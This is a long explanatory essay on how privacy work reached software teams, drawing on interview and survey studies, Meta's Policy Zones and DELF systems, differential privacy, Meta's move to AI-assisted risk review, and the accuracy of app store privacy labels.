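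The United States had the weakest law on paper of the four countries, but its companies were spending heavily on privacy, and their privacy officers described it as a matter of customers' trust that went well beyond what the statutes required. German companies had also expanded the role of their data protection officers and spread privacy expertise through their business units. Bamberger and Mulligan found a "compliance mentality" in Spain, where officers followed detailed rules and worked apart from the rest of the company. French officers also had a narrower role, although both Spain and France showed signs of change.

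Bamberger and Mulligan attribute part of the difference to how specific the rules were. If a regulator requires a company to register each database, a clerk can do it. If a regulator expects "reasonable" protection and punishes companies that fall short, somebody has to work out what is reasonable for each product, and that person needs to understand the product and have influence with senior managers. On this account, vague rules gave privacy officers more power inside their companies, which is an argument for the vagueness that critics of Article 25 complain about.

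The engineers' account was much less encouraging. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers over sixteen months in 2016 and 2017, and 14 lawyers at private firms. His article draws on those who had worked for technology companies. Many thought privacy meant giving users a notice or encrypting the data, which is roughly what Section 5 cases and breach laws had rewarded. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case from a five-minute video. Many had never seen the checklists and assessments that privacy officers had described to Bamberger and Mulligan. One engineer said that such tools "really could have helped us".

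The two studies are compatible, because a company can have a serious, well-paid privacy officer whose work never affects its code. Bamberger and Mulligan asked leading privacy officers about policies those officers had written, and Waldman asked the people who were supposed to follow such policies.

Google set up a privacy team in 2010 and accepted its FTC order in 2011. But several former Google designers told Waldman that privacy there between 2010 and 2016 was mostly about compliance and security. Waldman considered both the Google order and Facebook's 2012 order weak.

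At companies that had been through stronger intervention, by contrast, engineers could describe to Waldman specific ways they built privacy into their designs. One, recalling life under a consent order, said, "No one wants to be the one who's responsible for that happening again." Waldman concluded that the FTC should impose large penalties and demand specific changes to how companies are organised.

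### Was it the fine, the process or the fear?

Waldman's comparison is suggestive but weak evidence of cause. He did not pick his interviewees at random. About a third came through friends and colleagues of earlier interviewees, and he says they don't represent all engineers. He also kept the strongly regulated companies anonymous, so nobody can check how they differed from the rest. They may have been larger, with more money for privacy staff. An engineer who has lived through an investigation would also talk more fluently about privacy, whether or not the products improved. On the other hand, these companies did no worse than average, even though regulators tend to pursue companies that have behaved badly.

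Bamberger and Mulligan studied four countries that differ in far more than their rules. They point to Germany's broader ethical traditions, regulators' openness to outsiders, and public pressure, and they call their European lessons tentative. Neither study followed companies from before an order to after it, or compared them with similar companies that had no order.

Facebook comes closest to a before-and-after case because the same company worked under two orders. But between the two it paid a $5 billion fine, went through a worldwide scandal and came under the GDPR, so any improvement after 2019 could have several causes. Meta's own spending figure does help to separate the fine from the process. The company said in early 2024 that it had spent more than $5.5 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening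 privacy order*. If so, the programme had already cost more than the fine, and Meta must keep paying for it until the order ends. The fine was a single payment and didn't require engineers to change how they worked. But Meta has an incentive to quote a large number, and the amount spent doesn't show that users are better protected.

The third possible cause, fear of being next, could affect many more companies than the FTC has time to investigate. Privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that they studied the FTC's cases against other firms to learn what it expected. Some had their jobs because of cases against their own employers. Elsewhere the fear was weaker. A former general counsel of a New York technology company told Waldman that lawyers and executives had cited "the fairly low risk of an enforcement action" as a reason not to press engineers for changes. Fear therefore seems to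 have the most effect at companies that have already been caught, or that employ someone to read the FTC's orders against other companies.

Waldman would strengthen the fear through lawsuits. American carmakers improved fuel tanks, seat belts and doors after injured drivers began to win in court, but courts have dismissed many privacy claims because the plaintiffs couldn't show financial harm. Lawsuits by state governments may be more promising. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, after a jury found that the company had misled people about data privacy in the Cambridge Analytica affair (The Straits Times, *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*, 2026). A penalty of that size should worry other companies if it stands, but it came more than eight years after the scandal broke, and many of the managers who approved the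 original features have presumably moved on.

Bamberger and Mulligan favour open-ended rules, while Waldman wants specific demands, but the 2019 order suggests how a regulator could follow both. It sets detailed requirements for process but few for design, so somebody inside the company still has to think about each product. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right about why privacy officers gained influence, a longer list of approved designs would have made those officers less important.

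## Who carried privacy into software teams?

In the mid-1990s, the person who handled privacy at a large company was usually a low-ranking manager with little influence. Bamberger and Mulligan, in an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, recalled that companies had no privacy policy in some important areas and that staff did not follow the policies that existed. A large company today may have a chief privacy officer, a data protection officer, privacy engineers and privacy champions, with quite different powers.

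### What each role can decide

A chief privacy officer is a senior manager who sets a company's privacy policy and runs the staff who apply it. A strong one can delay a launch, or at least take the dispute to the chief executive. But the company grants that authority, so it varies between employers. Bamberger and Mulligan think the best chief privacy officers work partly outside the company, among regulators, campaigners and privacy officers at other firms, and warn their own companies what those people will object to.

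Bamberger and Mulligan use Yahoo as their example. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese authorities information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. The law had not changed, and Bamberger and Mulligan credit the privacy staff, whom Yahoo had given money and authority in the meantime. They may be right, but members of Congress had also called the company's leaders moral "pygmies" at a public hearing, which could have changed the leaders' minds without any help from the staff.

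The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines the position of data protection officer. Article 37 requires one at public authorities, and at organisations whose core activities involve large-scale, regular monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data. The organisation must involve the officer in good time in everything that concerns personal data. It may not tell her how to do her job or dismiss her for doing it, and she reports to the highest level of management.

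But the data protection officer has no right to instruct staff or enforce compliance, as Helbing notes in the legal commentary *Position of the Data Protection Officer*. At the food-delivery company, she could have advised that two years of exact location data was indefensible, and the head of product could have launched the feature anyway. Her advice would still have mattered, because a regulator who investigated later could have asked to see it.

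In 2023, 25 European regulators questioned organisations and their data protection officers and received more than 17,000 replies. According to the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), most officers said that their organisations usually consulted them and followed their opinions quite well. But some lacked money, independence or access to top management, and officers may be biased about their own influence.

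A privacy engineer makes decisions by building things. To apply the rule that the company must not keep data longer than necessary, she writes a program that deletes location data after 24 hours and a test that fails if it finds anything older. She might also write shared code that rounds every location before any other team receives it, so that developers get the safer version automatically, even if they have never thought about privacy. She usually can't cancel a product, but she can block a change to code she has the right to approve.

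A privacy champion is a member of an ordinary software team who promotes privacy there, often while doing another job. Champions can decide how to write their own code, but for everything else they have to persuade people.

### How fast the profession grew

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the field's main professional body, started in 2000. It had over 6,500 members by its tenth anniversary, according to the law firm Hunton's *IAPP Explores the Future of the Privacy Profession*, and about 25,000 in 2015. By the end of 2025 it had more than 90,000, according to the IAPP.

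The GDPR created jobs much faster than the profession expected. In 2016 the IAPP's *At least 28,000 DPOs needed to meet GDPR requirements* forecast how many data protection officers Europe would need. Three years later the IAPP (2019) estimated that 500,000 European organisations had registered one, and by 2023 its count had passed 700,000, a figure the EDPB (2024) cites. This comparison overstates the forecast's error, because the forecast counted officers and the later figures count organisations. A group of companies may share one officer, and an outside consultant can do the job under contract, so one person could be the registered officer for forty dental practices, with little time for each.

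*Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) found that about 70% of survey respondents at European organisations had at least one data protection officer, compared with 40% at North American organisations. The difference is probably due largely to the law, although many American companies give the same work to someone with another title.

The IAPP also sells exams. Its main certificates cover privacy law (CIPP), running a privacy programme (CIPM) and privacy in technology (CIPT). It had awarded 100,000 certificates of all kinds by the end of 2025. Some people hold several, so fewer than 100,000 people are certified.

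Universities did less to bring privacy into software teams. Carnegie Mellon University started a master's degree in privacy engineering in 2013, but most programmers never take a course like that. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (Tahaei, Vaniea and Rashid, 2023), which draws partly on interviews with 20 computer science students, warns that developers may neglect privacy even more than security.

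### What developers hear when someone says "privacy"

Most of the new officers were not programmers, so they needed developers to understand what they were asking for. Hadar, Hasson and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy by designers*, interviewed 27 developers between March 2013 and February 2014 about what they thought privacy meant. The developers designed software for telephone companies, hospitals, insurers and other businesses. The researchers compared their answers with the standard principles of data protection, such as asking for consent, collecting no more than necessary and letting people see their own records.

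Most of the 27 developers talked about hackers and passwords. When they defined privacy, only one mentioned collecting less data, and nobody mentioned letting people correct mistakes. All of them had used encryption. When asked for a privacy solution they had built themselves, 11 couldn't name one and 16 named one each. Only three of those solutions changed the system's structure so that its owner could not misuse the data, as David Chaum's digital coins do.

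A developer who thinks of privacy as security will protect data from outsiders but not limit how the company uses it. One of the 27 interviewees thought his company should delete obsolete business records, but said, "We do not delete [data]. Ever." Most of the others would have considered encrypting those records enough to protect privacy.

Seventeen of the 27 developers said handling privacy was not their responsibility, and six said it was. Their employers seem to have strongly influenced these views. Ten developers described companies with clear procedures and, in a few cases, workshops. The others felt they were expected to go along with practices that ignored privacy and often violated the company's own written policy. One sometimes wondered whether collecting certain data was legal, but added, "once I'm told to leave it, I go along with the organization."

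Hadar and colleagues concluded that what developers believe their employer really wants matters more than the law, the official policy or their own values. If so, a manager can undo a good policy by praising the team that ignored it. The study is small, relies on what developers said about themselves, and predates the GDPR, which one might expect to have changed things.

### Lawyers and developers after the GDPR

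In the autumn of 2022, Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues interviewed people in 16 countries for *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (2024). They began with developers and privacy experts, and soon learnt that the two groups seldom spoke to each other. Requirements went through a third person, such as a team leader or product manager, so the researchers recruited some of these coordinators too. They ended up with ten people from each of the three groups.

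Part of the trouble is that privacy requirements are hard to translate into engineering tasks. The researchers showed participants some typical requirements, including one for access control on a database. Six of the ten coordinators could not tell what they were supposed to build. To build access control, an engineer has to know which employees may see the data, whether they may change it, and whether the rule covers the whole table or only some columns. Time limits on storage can also be hard to implement. One coordinator pointed out that a form he had deleted would come back whenever the company restored a backup.

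Half of the lawyers, in turn, complained that they didn't get the information they needed about what data a product collected and where it went. Several also felt unwelcome, and one said, "You're always seen as the blocker."

Horstmann and colleagues found three ways that experts and developers communicated. In the most common, an expert sent a list of requirements and the developers had to work out the rest. This was typical when a company hired an outside expert only to write the list, because the contract was over by the time the developers had questions. In some teams, developers left questions as comments on the document and the experts replied there. In others, experts and developers met and worked out the requirements together.

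Checking was even weaker. Eight of the ten experts relied on other employees to tell them whether the developers had done what they asked, and five of them said they lacked the skills to check for themselves. One said, "It's normally just sent out and then that's it." At the delivery company, such an expert could have approved the feature on condition that coordinates stayed out of the server logs, then relied on a colleague to confirm that they had.

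The researchers recruited all their participants on Upwork, a freelancing website, so the study probably exaggerates how often experts become unavailable after writing the list. Part-time and freelance participants did report more trouble getting information than full-time staff. But small companies often rely on outside consultants for privacy, so the pattern may be accurate for them. The participating developers may also have been better informed than most, since about half of those invited declined.

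### What the champions did

Some developers took up privacy without being prompted by a lawyer. In the summer of 2020, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea interviewed 12 people whom others had recommended as the voice of privacy in their software teams (*Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, 2021). Eight had an official title or role in privacy or security, so not all of them were volunteers. Several people who saw the recruitment notice said they could have named a security champion more easily.

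The champions mostly talked to people. They answered questions on Slack, gave short talks, passed messages between lawyers and engineers, and read colleagues' designs before anyone wrote code. One liked to ask basic questions, such as "What can you learn about the user from this?", and thought they worked better than a compliance checklist. Drawing a diagram of the data could be enough to change a design. The same champion had watched developers look at their plans, realise that the sensitive data would be a nuisance to look after, and redesign the feature to use public data.

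Ten of the 12 champions used design and code reviews to promote privacy, and they thought reviews taught developers more than general awareness courses did. A new employee who attends a privacy talk in her first week has no feature to apply it to yet, and will probably forget it before she does. In a review, she has to solve a privacy problem in something she is building and explain her solution to someone who may reject it. One champion said that developers started to change after a review because they had seen how the reviewers thought. Training could also work if an expert taught a team about its own product. Compulsory training for a team that had made a mistake felt like punishment, and one champion warned that shaming developers teaches them to hide problems.

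Nobody tested this. The researchers did not measure what developers knew before and after a course or a review, and champions have some reason to think well of the reviews they run. Still, Waldman's interviews with engineers suggest the same thing.

Eleven of the 12 champions had met indifference or hostility. Colleagues told them that users didn't care, or that people with nothing to hide had nothing to fear. Nine had seen privacy lose out to speed, cost or new features. Eight said that privacy was hard to measure, which made it harder to argue for. For example, one company hid individuals by reporting on users only in groups, but its champion could not say whether a group should contain three people or a hundred.

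One woman said that colleagues overlooked her in meetings and that she had to raise her opinions through her director. She thought this also hurt the product, because some men on the team didn't see why a phone number needed special protection, while women knew that sharing one could lead to harassment.

### A central team, embedded staff or volunteers?

A central privacy team can apply the same standard to every product and is senior enough to refuse a launch. But it is remote from product teams, so it learns about features from forms, and developers may treat it like a police force. Placing privacy staff inside product teams solves much of that, since they hear about changes over lunch, weeks before anyone fills in a form. However, they could find it harder to say no, because they sit with the team all year and their bonuses may depend on its launch.

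Bamberger and Mulligan recommend both a powerful chief privacy officer at the centre and trained staff in the business units. That seems right to me for large companies, but the evidence comes from interviews at firms already known for good privacy work. Nobody has assigned similar teams to different arrangements and compared the products.

Volunteers cost companies the least but are also the least reliable option. Tahaei and colleagues suspect that privacy champions gather at companies that already care about privacy, which would leave few at the companies that need them most. The work also tends to go unrewarded. One software engineer told them that advocating for privacy was "not part of my job" and did little for promotion or pay. The same engineer had left an earlier employer over privacy concerns about a project.

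When an informal privacy champion leaves, the team loses the person who asked questions about privacy. Managers may not notice, because no post falls vacant and no form goes unfilled. A company can reduce the damage by making the role official, setting aside hours for it, naming a successor, and recording privacy decisions where developers already work. One champion's company did its privacy reviews in the developers' bug tracker, so a newcomer could look up why a feature worked as it did.

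Paid staff are vulnerable too. More than 80% of the privacy professionals in the 2024 survey had taken on extra duties, often including AI governance. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, reports that privacy teams have since been shrinking. EU law gives data protection officers some protection, because an organisation that must have one can't abolish the post and has to provide the resources for the work. No such rule protects privacy engineers or the hours that champions spend on reviews. After a round of cuts, the delivery company would still have an officer to advise it to delete location data after 24 hours, but it might have nobody who could check that the deletion program still worked.

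## Which parts of the work did software take over?

The food-delivery company's reviewer traced one location record through the code by hand and found it in three unexpected places. Tracing by hand works for one feature, but Meta's data warehouse holds millions of datasets, and programs move data between them tens of millions of times a day, according to Meta (2025). No team of reviewers could draw a diagram of those movements or keep it up to date. Large companies therefore wrote software for parts of the job, starting with those that need more patience than judgement.

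### Finding the data

A data inventory lists the personal data a company holds and where it keeps it. An inventory compiled by asking each team is outdated as soon as somebody adds a column of personal data to a table. Software can search the systems directly. Meta (2024) uses a machine-learning classifier to find the data that a new privacy rule covers, although engineers still inspect some code by hand.

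An inventory shows where data is stored. To find out where it goes, companies scan their code. A scanner reads a program without running it and follows a value from the line that collects it to the lines that store it or send it elsewhere. Meta combines these scans with logs from its running systems to map which datasets feed which others, a record engineers call data lineage. At the delivery company, a scan would probably have found the coordinates going to the analytics supplier. If it ran on every code change, it could have found them on the day the flow began.

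But the map doesn't stop anything. Meta tried combining it with permission checks at each dataset and found that people still had to audit too many datasets one by one.

### Limiting what people may do with it

The traditional safeguard is an access control list, which names the people and programs that may open a dataset but doesn't restrict what they do with the data. An analyst who may read customers' locations to investigate fraud could copy them into a table that the marketing team uses. A company can prevent this by keeping the data for each purpose in separate datasets, but separation and auditing became unmanageable at Meta's size.

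*Data Guard* (2025) describes a different approach at LinkedIn, a system that controls access to data by purpose. Such systems can refuse a request for a whole dataset or hide only the sensitive parts, such as a member's age when the purpose is advertising and she hasn't agreed to that use. According to slides by LinkedIn (2024), the company reroutes requests as they happen, so a program requests a table by its usual name and receives the filtered version. Rewriting every program to use the filtered data would have been slow and expensive.

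Meta's system, Policy Zones, also controls data after a program has read it. Engineers attach labels to data, and anything that a program derives from labelled data must be at least as restricted as the original. Meta's own example concerns records of when Messenger delivered each message:

1. An engineer writes the code that creates these records and attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA. A central file lists the purposes for which programs may use data with that label.
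2. The records travel through a queue into a dataset in the warehouse. Policy Zones checks that the queue and the dataset carry the label too.
3. A second engineer, who may never have heard of the rule, writes a daily query that counts the messages each user sent and saves the counts in a new table.
4. A parser works out which tables the query reads and which it writes. A checking service then compares their labels and tests the query's purpose against the allowed ones.
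5. The new table has no label, so the engineer gets an error message with suggested fixes, such as adding the label.
6. Once she has done so, the checking service issues a signed token, and the warehouse checks it before releasing the data.

If someone later trains a spam filter on the labelled data, the filter gets the label as well.

A new label could break hundreds of working programs, so Meta simulates the effects, suspends enforcement for the programs that would fail, and has engineers repair them before it starts blocking. A complex rule can require work from hundreds or thousands of engineers, and Meta needed years to connect its main systems.

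The labels also spread too far. One unnecessary read of a labelled table can restrict everything that a program derives from it, even a total that reveals nothing about anybody. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists this "label creep" among the main design problems. To limit it, Meta lets engineers drop the label at approved points, sometimes after an expert has reviewed the change. People still have to judge whether data is sensitive, but at far fewer places. In 2025 Meta still kept the old separate datasets for programs in languages that the parser can't analyse.

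Meta is also the only source on how well the system works. It reports trillions of consent checks an hour. That figure measures the system's size, but not how many forbidden uses it stopped or how many it missed because nobody had labelled the data. Other big companies have built similar tools, and Microsoft and LinkedIn joined Meta to compare them at the IAPP conference session *Automating Purpose Limitation with Meta, Microsoft, and LinkedIn* (2025).

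### Deleting it

When someone deletes a photo from a social network, its comments, tags and likes should be deleted too, and these may be stored in several databases. Developers used to write separate code for each kind of deletion, and they sometimes forgot.

*DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) measured how often developers handled deletion when the software didn't require it. Most of the team worked at Facebook, which was then introducing a deletion system called DELF at Instagram. Between April and July 2019, Instagram's developers could still create certain new links between pieces of data, such as a link from a photo to a person tagged in it, without specifying what should happen on deletion. Forty developers created 70 kinds of link and handled deletion for only 14 of them, or 20%. Some may have been waiting for the reminder that Facebook sent afterwards, so the result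 may overstate how often they forgot. Still, a company has little reason to publish such an unflattering figure unless it is roughly true.

Under DELF, a developer has to choose how a new type of data will be deleted before the company can collect any of it. For photos, for example, she marks the link from an account to its photos as "deep", so that deleting the account deletes the photos. She marks the link from a photo to its owner as "shallow", because deleting one photo should not delete the owner's account. DELF does the rest of the work when a user deletes something. It hides the item immediately, follows the links to everything else that should be deleted, and retries until the deletion is complete. It also keeps a log for a limited time so that engineers can undo a mistake.

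Developers still make wrong choices. For four days in June 2019, a senior privacy engineer checked every such choice at Facebook and agreed with 326 of 334 (97.6%). Developers there made about a hundred choices a day, so two or three a day would be wrong. A wrong choice may leave data behind, or let one user delete another's photo. DELF therefore compares the choices with real data and flags suspicious ones. By 2020, it had led developers to fix thousands of omissions and dozens of mistakes.

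The 20% is about whether developers remembered to make a decision about deletion, and the 97.6% is about whether they decided correctly. For the data it covers, DELF makes it almost impossible to forget the decision, but it only reduces errors of judgement. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also assumed that developers were honest, and they left out data warehouses, where a company often can't delete one person's records individually.

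### Publishing statistics without exposing anyone

The privacy champion who was unsure how many people a reported group should contain could not have found a right answer, because no group size is safe by itself. Suppose the delivery company publishes how many customers in each village ordered from a pharmacy, and one village has 41. Anna closes her account, and the company updates the number to 40. Anyone who knows that Anna left, and that nothing else changed, can tell that she used the pharmacy.

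Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined in 2006, solves this by adding random noise to the result. The noise has to be large enough that the published number would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Formally, a randomised procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results,

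Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, each result is equally likely with or without Anna's data, which protects her perfectly but makes the statistic useless. At ε = 0.5, no result can be more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with her data as without it.

One person can change a count by at most one, so the company can satisfy the formula by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, on which the likelihood of noise of size x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). At ε = 0.5, the average error is two customers. Suppose the page shows 44. If the true count is 41, which includes Anna, the noise was 3. If it is 40, which leaves her out, the noise was 4. Noise of 3 is 1.65 times as likely as noise of 4, so an observer who had thought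 the two counts equally likely would now be about 62% sure that the count includes Anna.

An error of two hardly matters in a city with 40,000 such customers, but it makes the count useless in a hamlet with three. The privacy losses also add up. If the company publishes ten such counts that all include Anna, the total ε can reach 5, and e^5 is about 148, so the company has to limit how many statistics it publishes. Somebody must also choose ε. The champion would still have to use her judgement, but she would know the consequences of each choice.

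Differential privacy suits totals and averages. It can't help with the "near you" list, because that feature needs one particular customer's location. The company also still holds the exact data, unless each phone adds noise before sending anything.

### Which tools researchers study

Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies published between May 2018 and March 2025. They assigned each study a main theme from a list of thirteen, and secondary themes where the evidence supported them. Only privacy-enhancing technologies were clearly a main theme more often than a secondary one. These technologies include differential privacy, computing on encrypted data, and training a model without gathering everyone's data in one place.

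Three themes were never the main subject of any study:

- data minimisation and purpose limitation;
- incident response, which covers what a company does after something has gone wrong;
- "lifelong management", which includes how long a company keeps data and how it deletes it.

Researchers can test a new noise-adding method on a public dataset, but to study deletion or a breach they need access to a working company. This probably explains much of the gap. DELF is useful partly because its developers had that access.

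The counting method exaggerates the neglect somewhat. Each study is assigned only one main theme, so a study of training models on users' phones may count under technologies even though it is partly about collecting less data. The search also required terms from privacy and software engineering, so it may have missed security researchers' work on incidents. But the detailed findings also suggest neglect. Borovits and colleagues found that few studies tested deletion controls and few reported a full rehearsal of an incident. They also found that written procedures drifted away from practice when no tool connected them to the release process.

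The delivery company's review depended mainly on whether the team needed the data at all, which scanners, labels and deletion systems can't determine. Meta has since tried to automate part of that judgment too.

### Meta automates the review itself

Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, partly because of its consent orders. Until recently, people did almost all of these reviews, and an update could not reach Meta's billions of users without the reviewers' approval.

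In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing risks and requirements. The team would then confirm itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide whether to request a human review.

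Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to call low-risk. Decisions about EU users were to stay with its European headquarters in Ireland.

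Former staff objected mostly to the new role of the product teams. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts", and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He accepted that automation could streamline reviews up to a point. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation because people can only review so much in a given time, but she wanted humans to check the systems.

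Krieger's objection is stronger than Meta's reply suggests, because experts can keep handling the novel cases only if somebody recognises them as novel. A busy team at the delivery company could honestly have ticked "no new risks" when it added pharmacies to the "near you" list.

Writing for the campaign group EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI can't identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns from its training, and that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would copy Meta's low standards. The first claim is too strong. A language model can read a plan for pharmacy listings and point out what the requests reveal about customers' health, even if no earlier reviewer wrote that down. The worry about standards is better founded, because the company decides what the model should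 accept. But EPIC's best example also counts against human review, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved a document that let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to automation had produced more accurate and reliable results, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that the cuts seem to have hit the teams responsible for complying with the 2019 FTC settlement. It also notes that the quoted parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta may simply have had too many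 staff after hiring heavily in the early 2020s.

Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026) gives a fuller account, in which AI fills in the standard forms, lists the relevant legal requirements, and scans product plans and code for problems before testing begins. In most cases it does "a first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. This gives people a larger role than the "instant decision" on the slide NPR saw. Meta may have changed the plan, or the experts may check only a sample of the AI's work.

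NPR's documents and the job cuts show that Meta set out to automate most reviews and that fewer people now do the work. The only evidence that the reviews improved is Meta's own word. Protti writes of "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate, no number of launches the AI stopped, and no comparison with human reviewers. Meta could estimate the error rate of automated approvals by having experts review a random sample without seeing the AI's answer, and publish how often they disagreed with it.

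Meta has published measurements for a related task, code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system that reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and released over 331,000 of them. Changes that went through it caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. But the system selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. It also checks whether code works, and working code can still collect too much data.

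InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta rose by 40%, based on internal documents about the company's wider use of AI that Reuters obtained. New and updated features rose by 36% over a year, so incidents may have kept pace with releases. The incident figure also combines outages with leaks and doesn't measure risk review directly, so it can't settle whether the automated reviews are worse.

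### Filling in a form or blocking a violation

Meta's AI reviewer and Policy Zones both count as privacy automation, but they do very different things when a developer makes a mistake. Suppose someone at the delivery company adds code that sends customers' coordinates to the analytics supplier:

| Tool | What happens to the coordinates | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| AI that completes the review form | They go to the supplier unless somebody acts on the form | The facts on the form and the decision |
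| Scanner that records data flows | They go to the supplier, and an alert appears | Reading the alert and fixing the code |
| Enforced label on location data | The program fails and they stay in the company | The label and the list of allowed purposes |
| Rounding on the phone | The supplier can get only a rough position | How much to round |

*PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared library that runs inside hundreds of Meta's systems at the point where a program reads data. Meta's engineers similarly distinguish the library's "observing" modules, which only record the access, from its "enforcing" modules, including Policy Zones, which can block it.

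"Technically impossible" is a matter of degree. An enforced label stops a careless developer, but the company can still remove the label or add advertising to the allowed purposes. Rounding the location on the phone is stronger, because the exact position never reaches the server. David Chaum's digital coins worked the same way.

Companies still need reviewers because the blocking tools enforce only the rules that somebody has written. A label can keep location data away from advertisers for the two years that a delivery company stores it, but a person has to judge whether two years is too long. If a company cuts its reviewers, the software will keep applying the old rules to new products.

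A form completed before launch can't list the reads an AI agent will choose later, and this weakness matters more as companies let agents work on their data. Nagabhairava and colleagues note that engineers may not know in advance which data an internal agent will read. PrivacyLib therefore links each read to the agent's session, so that a module can block it immediately.

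## How did privacy review reach companies without privacy staff?

Small teams make many of the apps on people's phones. For example, a company that makes an app for booking restaurant tables might have five people, one of whom writes most of the code. None of them is a lawyer, and they can't afford a privacy engineer. Teams like this learn about privacy mostly by themselves, or because a larger company demands answers about it.

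### What software teams know and do

*Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (Prybylo, Haghighi et al., 2024) surveyed 362 people in 23 countries in early 2023, almost five years after the GDPR took effect. They included 198 developers and designers, 70 managers, 40 testers and 54 security or privacy specialists. About half worked at companies with more than 100 employees, so the results describe software teams in general, not just those at small companies.

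In a survey of managers and developers, 52% of those at companies with up to 20 people said their company had no privacy officer or someone similar, and 32% said it did. Even at companies with more than 100 people, only 47% said yes, and 18% didn't know.

Only 43 of the 311 people who answered a question about privacy impact assessments (14%) said their team had made one. The GDPR requires an assessment only for high-risk uses, and a quarter of respondents weren't sure, so this isn't a compliance rate. About a quarter of developers had used privacy by design (46% knew of it, and 57% of those had used it). Most participants had taught themselves what they knew of privacy law, and about 70% of developers took privacy questions to the programmers' forum Stack Overflow at least once a month. The real picture may be worse, because participants knew in advance that the survey was about privacy,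 and people with no interest in it may have dropped out.

Hiring a privacy officer might help less than one would expect. Survey respondents whose company had one were more confident in the company's privacy measures, but they were not significantly more likely to report an impact assessment, and their companies had not had significantly fewer breaches. The sample included only 43 assessments, though, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

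The booking company depends on larger companies that have privacy staff. Apple and Google distribute its app, corporate customers buy its service, and Facebook lets its users log in with their Facebook accounts. Any of these companies can refuse to deal with it.

### The app stores' forms

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020. A developer who submits a new app or an update must state which of 32 kinds of data the app sends off the phone, such as precise location or an email address, and for which of six purposes. The developer must also say whether the data is linked to the user's identity or used to track them across other companies' apps. Google's version, the Data Safety form, became compulsory in July 2022. It covers 38 types of data, and developers must also state whether they share the data, encrypt it in transit and let users request deletion. Both stores hold developers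 responsible for data collected by outside code in their apps, such as advertising or analytics components.

For the booking company, this form may be the first time anyone asks what the analytics component collects. It has most of the signs of a routine review: it starts automatically with a release, everyone answers the same questions, the answers become a public record, and it can hold up an update. But nobody at the store has to check whether the answers are true, and Apple openly says it has not verified them, according to *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022).

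Apple required a privacy label only when a developer released a new version, so coverage grew slowly. *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found labels on 42% of apps in July 2021 and 86% in November 2025. On Google Play, *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) found that only 46.8% of apps with at least 1,000 downloads had a completed form ten months after the deadline. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that the share had risen markedly about a year later but was still well short of the mandate.

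### How accurate are the labels?

Xiao and colleagues ran 5,102 iPhone apps and monitored the data they sent. The privacy labels of 3,423 (67%) were wrong or incomplete, mostly because they left out data the app sent. The rate for the whole App Store is probably lower, since the researchers favoured apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels already didn't match their privacy policies.

Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues ran almost 5,000 popular free Android apps for *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024) and found that 81% had inaccurate forms. That figure includes apps that read undeclared data without sending it anywhere, which Google doesn't ask developers to declare. Forty-four percent of the apps sent out data without declaring it as shared, and even that figure may be a little high because Google exempts some kinds of sharing.

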